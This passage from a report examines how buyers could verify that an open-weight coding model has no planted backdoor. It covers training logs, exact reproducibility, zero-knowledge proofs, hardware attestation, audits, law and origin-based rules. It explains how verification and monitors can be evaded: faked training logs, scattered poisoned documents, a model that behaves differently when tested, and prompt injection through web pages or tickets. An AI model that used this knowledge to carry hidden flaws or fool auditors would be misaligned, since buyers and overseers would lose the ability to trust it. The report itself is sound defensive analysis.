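3. For each one, the verifier loads the starting checkpoint, trains on the recorded data and compares the result with the next checkpoint.
4. The segment passes if the two are close enough.

The same training gives slightly different results on different hardware, so the verifier has to tolerate small differences, which a cheat can exploit. Jia and colleagues argued that faking a log would take at least as much work as honest training, but later attacks disproved this. The entire original team co-wrote *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (Fang, Jia and colleagues, 2022), which concluded that nobody can build a provably robust version without a better theory of how deep learning works.

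*Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023) describes a related trick of replacing some training examples with others that change the parameters in almost the same way. This trick matters more to a buyer because a maker could, in principle, train on one set of documents and log another.

*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) describes a way to make training logs harder to fake. A maker could simply claim that the random starting values happened to be those of the finished model or, more subtly, steer training by choosing the order of ordinary examples. The method blocks both tricks by calculating the starting values and the data order from a fingerprint of the dataset. Changing one bit of the data changes the starting values and the order, so a maker can't easily work backwards from a finished model to a false log that fits it.

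Choi and colleagues also found a way to check every segment with little computation. A model is unusually good at predicting text it has just trained on, so the verifier can take 1% of the examples in each segment and see whether the model's predictions for them improve at the right checkpoint. These tests add about 1.3% to the computation used for training, plus the computation needed to rerun any segments that look suspicious. They tried the tests on models with up to 1 billion parameters.

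The verifier can't use these tests to check for examples it doesn't know about. When Choi and colleagues secretly added code equal to 5% of one segment's data, the memorisation test didn't detect it. However, the parameters had changed more than usual in that segment, and rerunning it exposed the addition. A smaller addition could go undetected, and Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot yet detect inserted backdoors.

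The method also doesn't cover reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own attempts at tasks, because the data doesn't exist in advance. Makers now train coding agents partly this way, so such a log would leave out an important part of their training.

### How many segments to rerun

Suppose a log has 1,000 segments and the verifier reruns 20 at random. If the maker altered one segment, the chance of rerunning it is 20/1,000, or 2%. For a 95% chance, the verifier would have to rerun 950.

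More extensive cheating is easier to catch. According to *SciCheck* (Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues, 2026), if the maker fabricated a fraction s of the segments and the verifier reruns k of them, the chance of catching at least one fabricated segment is at least 1 − (1 − s)ᵏ. If 50 of 1,000 segments are fabricated and the verifier reruns 20, that chance is at least about 64%.

The rule holds only if the maker can't predict which segments the verifier will choose. In *SciCheck*, the maker therefore records a fingerprint of the checkpoints on a tamper-evident ledger before the segments are drawn at random. Nguyen and colleagues tested the system on very small networks, with 100,000 to 500,000 parameters. Verification took 1.5 to 2.3 times as much work as retraining the network, mainly because the verifier trained a separate copy to learn what honest training looks like. Even so, none of the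 statistical detectors they tried could distinguish honest runs from fabricated ones that replayed genuine statistics, and only rerunning the segments exposed the fabrications.

The 250 poisoned documents in Souly and colleagues' experiment could all fit in one segment, and a verifier who checks 20 of 1,000 segments would have a 2% chance of checking that one. If the attacker scattered the documents at random, they would land in about 221 segments, and the verifier would have about a 99% chance of checking at least one of those segments. But the verifier would then have to detect the effect of one or two extra documents among perhaps hundreds of thousands, and a test that allows for hardware differences would probably miss it.

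### Repeating training exactly

Training results vary because computers round numbers. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and adds 1.00, 0.004 and 0.004. If it adds them from left to right, it rounds 1.004 down to 1.00 twice and gets 1.00. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 1.008, which rounds to 1.01. A graphics processor (GPU) adds many numbers in parallel, in an order that depends on its design, and the rounding differences build up during training.

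*Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) removed these differences by calculating with extra digits and rounding after each operation. Two machines can still round a number in opposite directions if it lies almost exactly on a rounding boundary, so the trainer records which way it rounded such numbers and the auditor rounds them the same way. The auditor needed only about 20 to 25 corrections per training step.

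This method produced identical models on three types of GPU. The largest model, GPT-2, had 117 million parameters. Training took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long as usual, and auditing took 1.3 to 1.7 times as long. The auditor has to repeat the whole training run, and the maker must trust the auditor with the data and parameters.

Disputes are easy to settle when training can be reproduced exactly. Both parties keep a fingerprint of every checkpoint. If their final fingerprints differ, they compare the ones from halfway through training, then from halfway through whichever half contains the first difference, and so on. With 1,000 checkpoints, this takes about ten comparisons. A judge can then repeat only the training between the last matching checkpoint and the first differing one to see who is right.

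OPEN-1B, with 1.61 billion parameters, seems to be the largest language model designed so that its training can be repeated exactly. Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (*OPEN-1B*, 2026) trained it at the company Gensyn, using software that does every sum in the same order on every supported chip. They published the data, the code, a checkpoint every 100 steps and a fingerprint for every step. An auditor can replay a step on an ordinary computer and should get exactly the same bits.

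The run took 28 days on 48 H100 GPUs. A single H100 would need more than three and a half years to replay it all, so Gensyn wants many volunteers to check different steps. Replaying a step exactly would reveal even a single undeclared document in it. But if volunteers replay only 2% of the steps, they have a 2% chance of including the one with the extra document.

The software was also about five times slower than ordinary training software. Partly for this reason, Gensyn trained OPEN-1B on a tenth as much text as was used for the similarly sized OLMo 2 1B, and OPEN-1B averaged 50.1 on ten standard benchmarks, compared with 61.5 for OLMo 2 1B. DeepSeek-R1 has more than 400 times as many parameters as OPEN-1B, and its maker would have to pay for the slower training at that scale.

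### Proofs that keep the data secret

A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (2024) introduced Kaizen, a system that applies such proofs to training. In outline, it works like this:

1. The maker publishes commitments to the dataset and the model. These are short codes that fix the contents without revealing them.
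2. The maker turns the training calculations into equations that hold only if the calculations are correct.
3. It produces a compact proof that all the equations hold.
4. The verifier checks the proof against the commitments, without seeing the data or the model.

The verifier doesn't need to trust an auditor or repeat the training, but the maker has to do much more computation. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that Kaizen took 882 seconds to prove one training step of an image model with 10.1 million parameters, while checking the proof took 0.13 seconds. At that rate, proving OPEN-1B's 80,957 steps would take more than two years, and OPEN-1B is about 160 times larger than the image model.

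Other systems have similar limits. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) found relatively few publications on proofs of training, and most of the early ones covered simple models. In *SUMMER*, Li and Fan (2025) extended these proofs to recurrent networks, an older design for processing text and other sequences.

Fine-tuning is a more realistic target for proof because it is shorter and sometimes changes only a small set of added parameters. *VeriLoRA* (2025) describes a proof that covers every stage of this kind of fine-tuning on language models. If the system supported Cursor's method, Cursor could use such a proof to show how it fine-tuned Kimi K2.5 without revealing its data. The proof would not show how Kimi's maker trained the original model.

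Liang and colleagues' own system proves a model's test score instead of its training history. The maker commits to a model, the auditor then chooses the test, and the maker proves how the model scored. Liang and colleagues estimate that the proof would take 131 seconds for a model with 13 billion parameters, a figure they got by adding up the times for separate operations.

This would prevent the maker from training on the benchmark questions or substituting a better model for the test, but it would do nothing about a dormant backdoor. Liang and colleagues warn against treating their certificate as a broader guarantee of a model's safety or provenance.

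### Attestation by secure hardware

Some processors can run a program in a protected area that even the computer's owner can't read or alter. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) explains how such a chip proves what it is running, a process called attestation. When the program starts, the chip takes a fingerprint of the software and signs it with a key that traces back to the manufacturer. A customer elsewhere can check the signature before trusting the results.

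For training, the program could also take fingerprints of the dataset and the finished model, so that the signature linked the program, the dataset and the model. *PAL*M* (2026) notes that recent GPUs such as the H100 can do heavy computation, including training, inside the protected area. For older GPUs, *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) proposes a protected processor that controls the training and redoes a random sample of the GPU's work.

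Attestation adds much less overhead than a zero-knowledge proof. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) puts the slowdown at under 7% for running a model with 8 billion parameters and close to zero for one with 70 billion. Training could slow down more because it involves more communication between chips.

Attestation could also help a customer who rents a model and never receives the file. The provider's hardware could prove which file it had loaded and so establish its authenticity.

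The customer then has to trust the chip's manufacturer and its security. Srivastava and colleagues point out that the guarantee disappears if an attacker extracts the signing key from even one GPU. A model's maker has physical control of its own machines, which makes this attack easier to attempt, especially with a government's help.

### A correct record of poisoned data

If one of these methods worked perfectly on the largest models, the payments company would know that the model was trained only on the declared dataset. The proof would still be valid if that dataset contained a poisoned web page, because the maker did train on that page. A dishonest maker could also put poisoned documents in the declared dataset and hope nobody noticed them.

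Donaghy and colleagues argue that their method lets an auditor be "absolutely certain which biases may be present" in a model. But an auditor can be certain which documents the maker used without knowing what the model learned from them.

Proof of origin still makes an attack riskier for the maker, who could no longer plant a flaw with secret data and would have to leave evidence where an auditor might find it, even years later. This deters attacks only if someone inspects the data.

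OPEN-1B's dataset has 332 million documents, including 27 million code files. At the same 2% false-alarm rate, Lamerton and Roger's monitor would flag about 550,000 harmless code files. The payments company could narrow the search to files that mention its payment library. If there were 5,000 of these, one programmer could review them in about five months at ten minutes each. This would be a good use of open data, although it would miss poisoned files that don't mention the library.

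### Who could repeat or read OLMo's training

The Allen Institute for AI released its OLMo models with their data, code and training recipe as well as their parameters. Donaghy and colleagues class them as open source but not exactly reproducible. Someone who followed the recipe would get a similar model but couldn't tell whether the remaining differences came from rounding or from a few undisclosed documents.

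A well-funded university group could afford to repeat the training of a small model such as OLMo 2 1B, which was trained on 4 trillion tokens. In Gensyn's tests of a similarly sized model, 48 H100 GPUs with ordinary software processed about 1.14 million tokens a second. At that rate, 4 trillion tokens would take about 41 days. If renting each GPU cost $3 an hour, the total would be about $140,000. Training a 32-billion-parameter model on the same text would take roughly 20 times as much computation and cost nearly $3 million. A government laboratory could pay that to repeat an important run, but few buyers would.

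No organisation could read all the data. Four trillion tokens is about 3 trillion words, which would take one person 100,000 working years to read at 250 words a minute. People can read samples and search results, but automated tools have to check the rest.

Researchers can learn more from repeating the training if they change something. For example, if an open model wrote weaker code for certain customers, they could remove the documents about those customers, train again and see whether the gap disappeared. This would test whether the documents caused the gap, which outsiders can't test properly on DeepSeek-R1. The researchers wouldn't need to repeat the original training exactly.

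### Whether models have an equivalent of double-compiling

The classic answer to Thompson's compiler attack is diverse double-compiling, described by Wheeler, in *David A. Wheeler's Page on Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*. In the simplest case, the tester has a suspicious compiler and its source code, and the compiler is supposed to have compiled itself:

1. The tester compiles the source with a second, unrelated compiler. The resulting binary contains different bits from the suspicious one but should behave in the same way.
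2. The tester uses this new binary to compile the same source again.
3. The tester compares the second result with the suspicious binary. If they match bit for bit, the suspicious binary corresponds to its source.

An attacker would have to corrupt both compilers in compatible ways to escape detection, and the defender chooses the second one. Wheeler demonstrated the method on four compilers, including the widely used GCC and one corrupted on purpose.

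A match shows that people can learn what the compiler does by reading its source, but not that the compiler is harmless. Wheeler gives the example of a Microsoft compiler that added poorly documented data-reporting calls to programs. Double-compiling would not typically detect these calls.

For a model, the source would be the data, code and settings, which few buyers have, and the compiler would be the training software and hardware. OPEN-1B comes fairly close to allowing the same check, because anyone can replay its training steps on different kinds of chips and compare the results bit by bit. But the auditors all use Gensyn's library, so a hidden flaw in it could affect the original run and every replay in the same way.

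A closer equivalent would need another team to write its own training software that rounds every number exactly as Gensyn's does. Wheeler's two compilers can produce different binaries because the comparison comes after a second round of compiling. Writing such training software would be demanding, but it looks possible.

Even then, reviewers could not read the data as they would source code. A programmer can usually tell what a line of code will do, but nobody can reliably predict what behaviour a training document will produce in combination with millions of others.

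If a maker trains a model on an older model's answers, the auditor also has to consider the older model's origin, because it plays a role like that of the parent compiler. Training on a different older model's answers would produce a different new model, so comparing the two new models bit for bit would not help. The auditor could still compare their behaviour, for example by checking whether both left out the same access checks, but this would be an ordinary black-box test.

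### What makers would have to disclose

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) expects model makers to be unwilling to reveal their data, parameters and settings to a verifier. Good data and training methods are expensive to develop, and a competitor could copy them. This is a strong argument against publishing everything but a weaker one against a confidential inspection. Choi and colleagues suggest giving the verifier only fingerprints of the files and keeping the full files on an isolated computer cluster that both sides trust. The maker of an open-weight model has already published its parameters, so it would mainly be protecting its data and methods.

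Copyright is harder to deal with. A maker may not have the right to redistribute the books, articles and code it trained on, and a detailed list could help the copyright holders sue. A confidential inspection avoids redistribution but still creates evidence that a court might demand. This legal risk explains why a maker would not disclose its training data, but it is not a reason for a buyer to trust that data.

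Privacy is a good reason not to publish training data that contains medical records or users' conversations. Zero-knowledge proofs and secure hardware can prove that the maker trained the model on such data without revealing it. They can't show that the data hasn't been poisoned unless someone also defines a test for poisoning and runs it on the data.

The extra computation is a fair objection to exact repetition, which slowed OPEN-1B's training by a factor of five, and to full zero-knowledge proofs. It doesn't justify failing to sign a model or keep training records, which take little computation. Choi and colleagues' checks would also add relatively little, since large training runs already save checkpoints routinely.

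The table shows what each method could establish if the maker cooperated and the method worked at the necessary scale.

| Method | Average competence | No serious accidental weakness | No planted flaw | Authenticity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signature | No | No | Reveals tampering after signing | Yes |
| Bill of materials | No | Lists only the weaknesses the maker declares | Lists only the data the maker declares | Only with a signed fingerprint |
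| Training log with random reruns | No | No | Can expose large undeclared changes, but probably not a small backdoor | Yes, if the log ends with the buyer's file |
| Exact repetition of every step | No | No | Excludes undeclared data, but not poison in declared data | Yes |
| Zero-knowledge proof of training | No | No | Excludes undeclared data, but not poison in declared data | Yes, for the committed model |
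| Zero-knowledge proof of a test score | Yes, for the tested tasks | Partly, for the tested tasks | No | Shows that the score belongs to the committed model |
| Hardware attestation | No | No | Can exclude undeclared data if the hardware is secure, but not poison in declared data | Yes, including for rented models |
| Fully open data and code | No | Helps researchers find causes | Allows a search, but can't prove that nothing is there | Only with a signature or exact repetition |

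## Independent audits, certification and purchasing rules

A maker that won't publish its training data could let an independent auditor inspect the data in confidence and tell buyers the result. Security products have gone through this kind of inspection for decades. Laboratories evaluate products such as smart cards, firewalls and operating systems under the main international standard, Common Criteria (ISO/IEC 15408).

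### How Common Criteria works

A Common Criteria certificate takes four steps:

1. The maker names the exact version and configuration of the product.
2. It states which threats the product must resist, where the product will run and which security functions deal with each threat. Many makers start from a protection profile, a standard set of requirements for one type of product, which buyers can help to write.
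3. A licensed laboratory studies the product and the maker's development process, runs tests and tries to break in.
4. A national certification body checks the laboratory's work and issues the certificate.

The standard defines seven levels of scrutiny. At the first, the laboratory mostly tests the product against its documentation. By the fourth, it also reads source code and checks how the maker controls changes, protects its offices and delivers the finished product. The seventh requires a formal mathematical treatment of the design. A higher level means that the laboratory has examined the product more thoroughly, but the product doesn't necessarily have better security features. A maker that later changes the product must show that the change is minor or pay for a new evaluation.

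Certified products can still have serious flaws. In 2017, a team led by Masaryk University researchers found that chips made by Infineon generated weak encryption keys. Some of those chips had Common Criteria certificates at level five or above, and Estonia had used them in about 750,000 identity cards. Nobody has shown that the flaw was deliberate.

### Which parts carry over to a model

The version of an open-weight model is easy to define, because a fingerprint identifies the file. A certificate would also have to name the agent software and standing instructions, since both affect the code the model writes.

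The requirement is hard to write because "contains no planted flaw" is too general for a laboratory to test. A laboratory could test whether a model includes access checks equally often for every customer on a list. A group of banks could put many such requirements into a protection profile for coding models, but the certificate would cover only the flaws that the banks had thought of.

Evidence about how a model was developed would be especially useful. A laboratory could check who can add training data, whether anyone reviews new sources, and whether one employee can alter a checkpoint unnoticed. Controls over these steps make it harder for insiders to plant a flaw, and a buyer can't see them in the finished file.

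Nobody can yet trace a requirement for an AI model, such as "always checks who may read a record", to a set of parameters. When a laboratory evaluates a firewall, it can trace a requirement to a part of the design and then to the code that implements it. Common Criteria requires design evidence from its second assurance level upwards, in increasing detail. The certification body that the TrojAI programme's final report called for could therefore certify versions, development controls and test results, but it would have no equivalent of reading the source code.

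### The case for deeper access

Most outside assessors of closed models can only send prompts. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper et al., 2024) made the early case against this. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) summarises the argument that assessors can try only a limited number of inputs, their assumptions shape which inputs they choose, and they may misjudge why the model answered as it did. Casper and colleagues wanted auditors to also see the model's internals and information about its design and training.

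In *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, Tlaie and Farrell (2025) compare black-box testing to doing biology without a microscope. They note that European law already gives auditors of very large online platforms access to source code and relevant data. They also expect access to a model's internals to help auditors find hidden backdoors, partly by studying gradients, which show how small changes in an input or parameter affect the output.

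Later experiments make gradients look less promising, since every search that used them in *ToxScreen* failed. Access to training data has been more useful, at least against poison as blatant as Lamerton and Roger's.

Hurel and colleagues, who wrote their report for the British defence institute RUSI after workshops and consultations with 39 experts, divide access into three levels:

- Black-box access allows prompts and answers, with only basic documentation.
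- Grey-box access adds partial information about the model's internals, the ability to fine-tune it, and more detail about its training.
- White-box access includes all the parameters, the training data and the development records.

They considered only closed models. The payments company, by contrast, can read every parameter of its open-weight model but knows almost nothing about the data. It could buy an inspection of the parameters elsewhere, so it needs an auditor who can get access to the maker's data and records.

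### What an auditor could conclude at each level

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels for audits of the companies that make the most capable models. The table gives the paper's cost estimates, which it calls very uncertain, and shows how its description of each level applies to planted flaws.

| Level | What the auditor gets | What the auditor could conclude about planted flaws | Cost |
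|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A few weeks or months of prompting several versions of a model, with limited internal information | The tests found none, but the maker could have concealed one | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| 2 | Several months, partial access to internals, samples of training data and logs, and staff interviews | The maker followed its stated controls wherever the auditor looked, assuming it wasn't actively deceiving the auditor | $1 million or more |
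| 3 | Several years, full access to models and training data, and continuous monitoring | There was no large undisclosed training run, and a search of the data found nothing | Several million dollars a year |
| 4 | Continuous checks by independent teams, with secure hardware and surprise inspections | There was no undisclosed training, even on a fairly small scale and even if the maker tried to cheat | Several million dollars a year |

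In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues thought only the first level could be achieved immediately. They expected the second to be achievable by the middle of the year with investment, and thought the third and fourth might be possible in 2027.

The payments company would learn little about planted flaws from the first level that it couldn't learn from its own tests. No one outside the maker sees training data until the second level. Suppose an attacker had put 250 poisoned documents in a dataset as large as OPEN-1B's, and the auditor drew 1% of the documents at random. The sample would have about a 92% chance of including at least one poisoned document. But it would contain 3.3 million documents, and a monitor with a 2% false-alarm rate would flag about 66,000 harmless ones.

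Even the fourth level could easily miss poison that an outsider had slipped into the declared data, because it is mainly meant to catch a company that lies about what it trained or how it used its computers.

### Secrecy, security, independence and cost

Makers of closed models worry that an auditor could leak their parameters or methods. Tlaie and Farrell describe a partial solution that lets the auditor run any program on the model but not copy the parameters. For an open-weight model, only the data, methods and internal records would need protection.

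Auditors' access also creates new ways to attack a model. Hurel and colleagues list theft, stolen login details and manipulation of the model among the risks. An auditor who can change the parameters, or a hacker using that auditor's account, could plant a flaw. The maker can prevent this by giving the auditor a separate copy and checking that the fingerprint of the released file hasn't changed.

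A company that chooses and pays its own auditor can choose a lenient one. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo et al., 2013) reports an experiment on pollution audits in Gujarat, India. Some factories hired their own auditors as usual. For others, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. The assigned auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution standard, and their factories then polluted less.

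Auditing a model is much less routine than measuring smoke, but the incentives are similar. Brundage and colleagues recommend that someone other than the audited company pay for audits at their third level and above. They also want an official body to supervise auditors and withdraw accreditation from bad ones. Brundage founded AVERI, an institute that promotes such audits. AVERI's donors include an AI insurance company and employees of leading AI companies, according to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits*. Google supported the work of Hurel and colleagues. These ties don't refute their arguments, but most people with the necessary expertise have a stake in the outcome.

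Cost matters less for a popular model than the table suggests. If 1,000 companies split a $1 million audit equally, each would pay $1,000. Getting them to share the cost would be difficult, since any company could wait for the others to pay and then read the report. The maker of a free model may not earn enough from it to pay for an audit. A government or an industry association would be more likely to pay.

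Audits can also go out of date. Brundage and colleagues warn that a conclusion about a company's system can become misleading within days or weeks, and recommend that audit findings lapse automatically when their assumptions no longer hold. This is less of a problem for an open-weight model because the downloaded file never changes. An audit that took six months would still apply to that file, though by then the payments company might want a newer model.

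### What governments have tested

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, has published several evaluations of Chinese models. Its mandate, which Hurel and colleagues quote, includes evaluating rival countries' systems for "backdoors and other covert, malicious behavior". None of the evaluations described here reports a test for planted flaws.

CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks in cybersecurity, software engineering, science, mathematics and abstract reasoning, and compared its cost with an American model's. The results are good evidence about average competence because CAISI chose its benchmarks in advance and kept some tasks private. The table shows the two software engineering benchmarks.

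| Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Verified, public | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| PortBench, private | 78% | 60% | 44% |

DeepSeek's model scored 7 points below the leader on the public benchmark and 34 points below on the private one, PortBench. DeepSeek may have trained its model with the public benchmark in mind, but the tasks also differ, since PortBench requires translating whole tools from one programming language to another. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose for its own report, the model looked about as capable as American models released two months earlier, while CAISI estimated that it was eight months behind.

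In July 2026, CAISI and its British counterpart, UK AISI, tested whether Kimi K3 could carry out cyberattacks. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model completed 17 of the 32 steps of a simulated attack on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. These results help a government judge what criminals could do with the model, but they provide no evidence about whether it would weaken the payments company's code.

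NIST's earlier *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* was more relevant to the company's concerns, covering security and censorship as well as performance, cost and adoption. The most secure DeepSeek model was on average 12 times as likely as leading American models to follow malicious instructions meant to divert it from a user's task, according to Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025). An attacker can exploit this weakness by putting instructions in a web page or support ticket that the model reads, without planting anything in the model itself. DeepSeek's models also gave four times as many inaccurate or misleading answers to politically sensitive questions as the American models did.

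CAISI may have run tests for backdoors that it hasn't published. NIST announced that CAISI has agreed to help the General Services Administration, which buys for the federal government, evaluate AI during procurement. That would be a good time to compare the code a model writes for different customers, a test that doesn't need the maker's cooperation.

### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act comes closest to requiring disclosure of training data. Anyone who offers a general-purpose model in the EU, including an open-weight model, must publish a summary of the content used to train it. The requirement has applied to new models since August 2025, and makers of older ones have until August 2027 to comply.

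The official template for the summary asks for the names of large public datasets and descriptions of other sources. For data collected from the web, the maker lists the top 10% of domains by amount of content collected, and smaller companies can list fewer. Poisoned documents like the 250 in Souly and colleagues' study could therefore sit on obscure sites that no summary mentions. Even for the sites it lists, the summary doesn't identify individual documents, because it is mainly meant to help copyright holders and others protect their rights.

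For the most capable models, the act also requires adversarial testing, assessment of serious risks and adequate cybersecurity. A maker might search for planted flaws as part of this work, but the act doesn't prescribe a method or a pass mark. The accompanying code of practice promises outside evaluators "sufficient access, information, time and resources", but Hurel and colleagues note that no one has agreed on what counts as sufficient.

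California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety policies, report serious incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers. The policies must explain how the developer protects unreleased parameters from unauthorised changes, including changes by its own staff. This could deter an employee from planting a flaw, but it wouldn't deter the company from authorising one. SB 53 doesn't require developers to disclose training data, although another California law, AB 2013, requires a high-level summary of it.

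The law also targets much larger dangers than a missing access check. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. By DeepSeek's own figures, training the base model for DeepSeek-R1 took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations, roughly a thirtieth of that threshold.

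New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety policies and report critical incidents within 72 hours. A first violation can bring a fine of up to $1 million. The act doesn't require these developers to publish their training data or search for planted flaws.

Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, it is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028. How much those audits reveal about planted flaws will depend on their scope. An auditor who only checks whether a developer follows its own safety policy would look for poisoned data only if the policy included a commitment to do so.

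Auditors also have to consider what Brundage calls the "Volkswagen problem" (Rozenshtein and Brundage, 2026). Volkswagen sold cars that recognised emissions tests and polluted less during them. Regulators could measure the same cars on the road, but to check a model in use, an auditor needs samples of its real work, which often belong to the maker's customers.

### Judging a model by its country of origin

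A buyer who can't inspect a model's training can still find out where its maker is based. Booz Allen wants the Chinese models it tested banned from American government and critical infrastructure. In April 2025, a House committee suggested barring federal agencies and contractors from buying Chinese models, according to Gizmodo's *U.S. House Panel Says China's DeepSeek AI Is a 'Profound Threat'*.

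The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party published a broader investigation in November 2026, after requesting documents and briefings from Airbnb, DoorDash and Cursor's developer, Anysphere. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) lists some of the investigation's 12 recommendations, including barring Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure functions, testing Chinese models systematically, and creating a bill of materials for AI.

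Much of the committees' case concerns dangers other than planted flaws. They warn that American companies could become dependent on cheap Chinese models, that Chinese developers copied American ones, and that criminals can use open-weight models in attacks. These may be good reasons for a national policy, but a bank that stops using DeepSeek is no safer from criminals who use it.

China has raised similar concerns about American products. In July 2026, a vulnerability database run by its industry ministry warned that several versions of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, sent sensitive information to remote servers without users' consent. *Beware the 'Trojan horse' lurking in the era of AI* (2026), an editorial in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, says the information included users' locations and identity markers. It cites a Washington Post report that Anthropic had quietly deployed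 the software to spy on customers in China. A member of the Claude Code team described it as an experiment to prevent account abuse and detect attempts to copy the model.

The incident involved the tool's ordinary code, not the model's parameters, so it is not evidence of a backdoor in Claude itself. A developer discovered it by taking the code apart. The incident shows that a maker's home country is a poor guarantee for foreign customers. A buyer who tested only the model, or tested the tool only outside China, could easily have missed the problem.

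The best argument for an origin rule is that current tests can't settle whether a model has a planted flaw, so a buyer has to consider who has the motive and power to plant one. China's National Intelligence Law obliges organisations to support the state's intelligence work. An American agency can question an American company's staff and seize its records, but it would have little chance of doing either with a Chinese maker. Waiting for proof can also be expensive. The House committees cite Huawei and ZTE, whose network equipment Congress eventually spent $5 billion to replace.

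A clean test doesn't remove this concern. Suppose a buyer believed that one in 100 models from one country had a planted flaw, compared with one in 1,000 from another. If a scan caught half the flaws and raised no false alarms, about one in 200 of the first country's models that passed would still have a flaw, compared with one in 2,000 of the second's. Models from the first country would still be about ten times as likely to be flawed. But nobody knows the original figures, and a buyer could choose almost any ratio to justify a decision already made.

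The case against an origin rule is that a model's country of origin is a poor guide to whether it can be trusted. Booz Allen's own results varied widely among Chinese makers. An outsider can poison web pages that both American and Chinese makers collect for training. An employee or hacker can also plant a flaw in an American model, and an origin rule may lead the buyer to stop looking for one.

Many models don't have a single country of origin. The American company behind Cursor built Composer 2 on Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model. In a joint advisory in September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese companies of extracting billions of tokens from American models to improve their own. To apply an origin rule, a buyer would need a reliable record of each model's lineage, and the maker may be the only one who has it.

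The rule could also leave a buyer with less evidence. Hedlin (2026) notes in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that most of the capable open-weight models are Chinese. If the payments company replaced one with a closed American model, the maker would be subject to American courts, but the company could no longer scan the parameters, keep a fixed version or run the model without an outside connection.

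Remler (2026) argues in *Test, Standardize, Restrict* that neither banning Chinese models nor ignoring their risks would serve American interests. Restricting models by country of origin is easiest to defend for a few uses, such as weapons and power grids, where a planted flaw could do enormous harm and a foreign government has an obvious motive to plant one. There, it is a reasonable precaution even without evidence against a particular model, but it shouldn't count as evidence in favour of the replacement.

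For ordinary business software, a buyer could ask every maker for a signed file, a list of data sources and parent models, a record of who could change the training data, access for an independent auditor, and compensation if any of the statements prove false. The payments company has little power to demand this from the maker of a free download, whose licence usually offers the model "as is", without a warranty. It has more power over a cloud provider that charges for running the model, and a government that buys for hundreds of agencies has even more.
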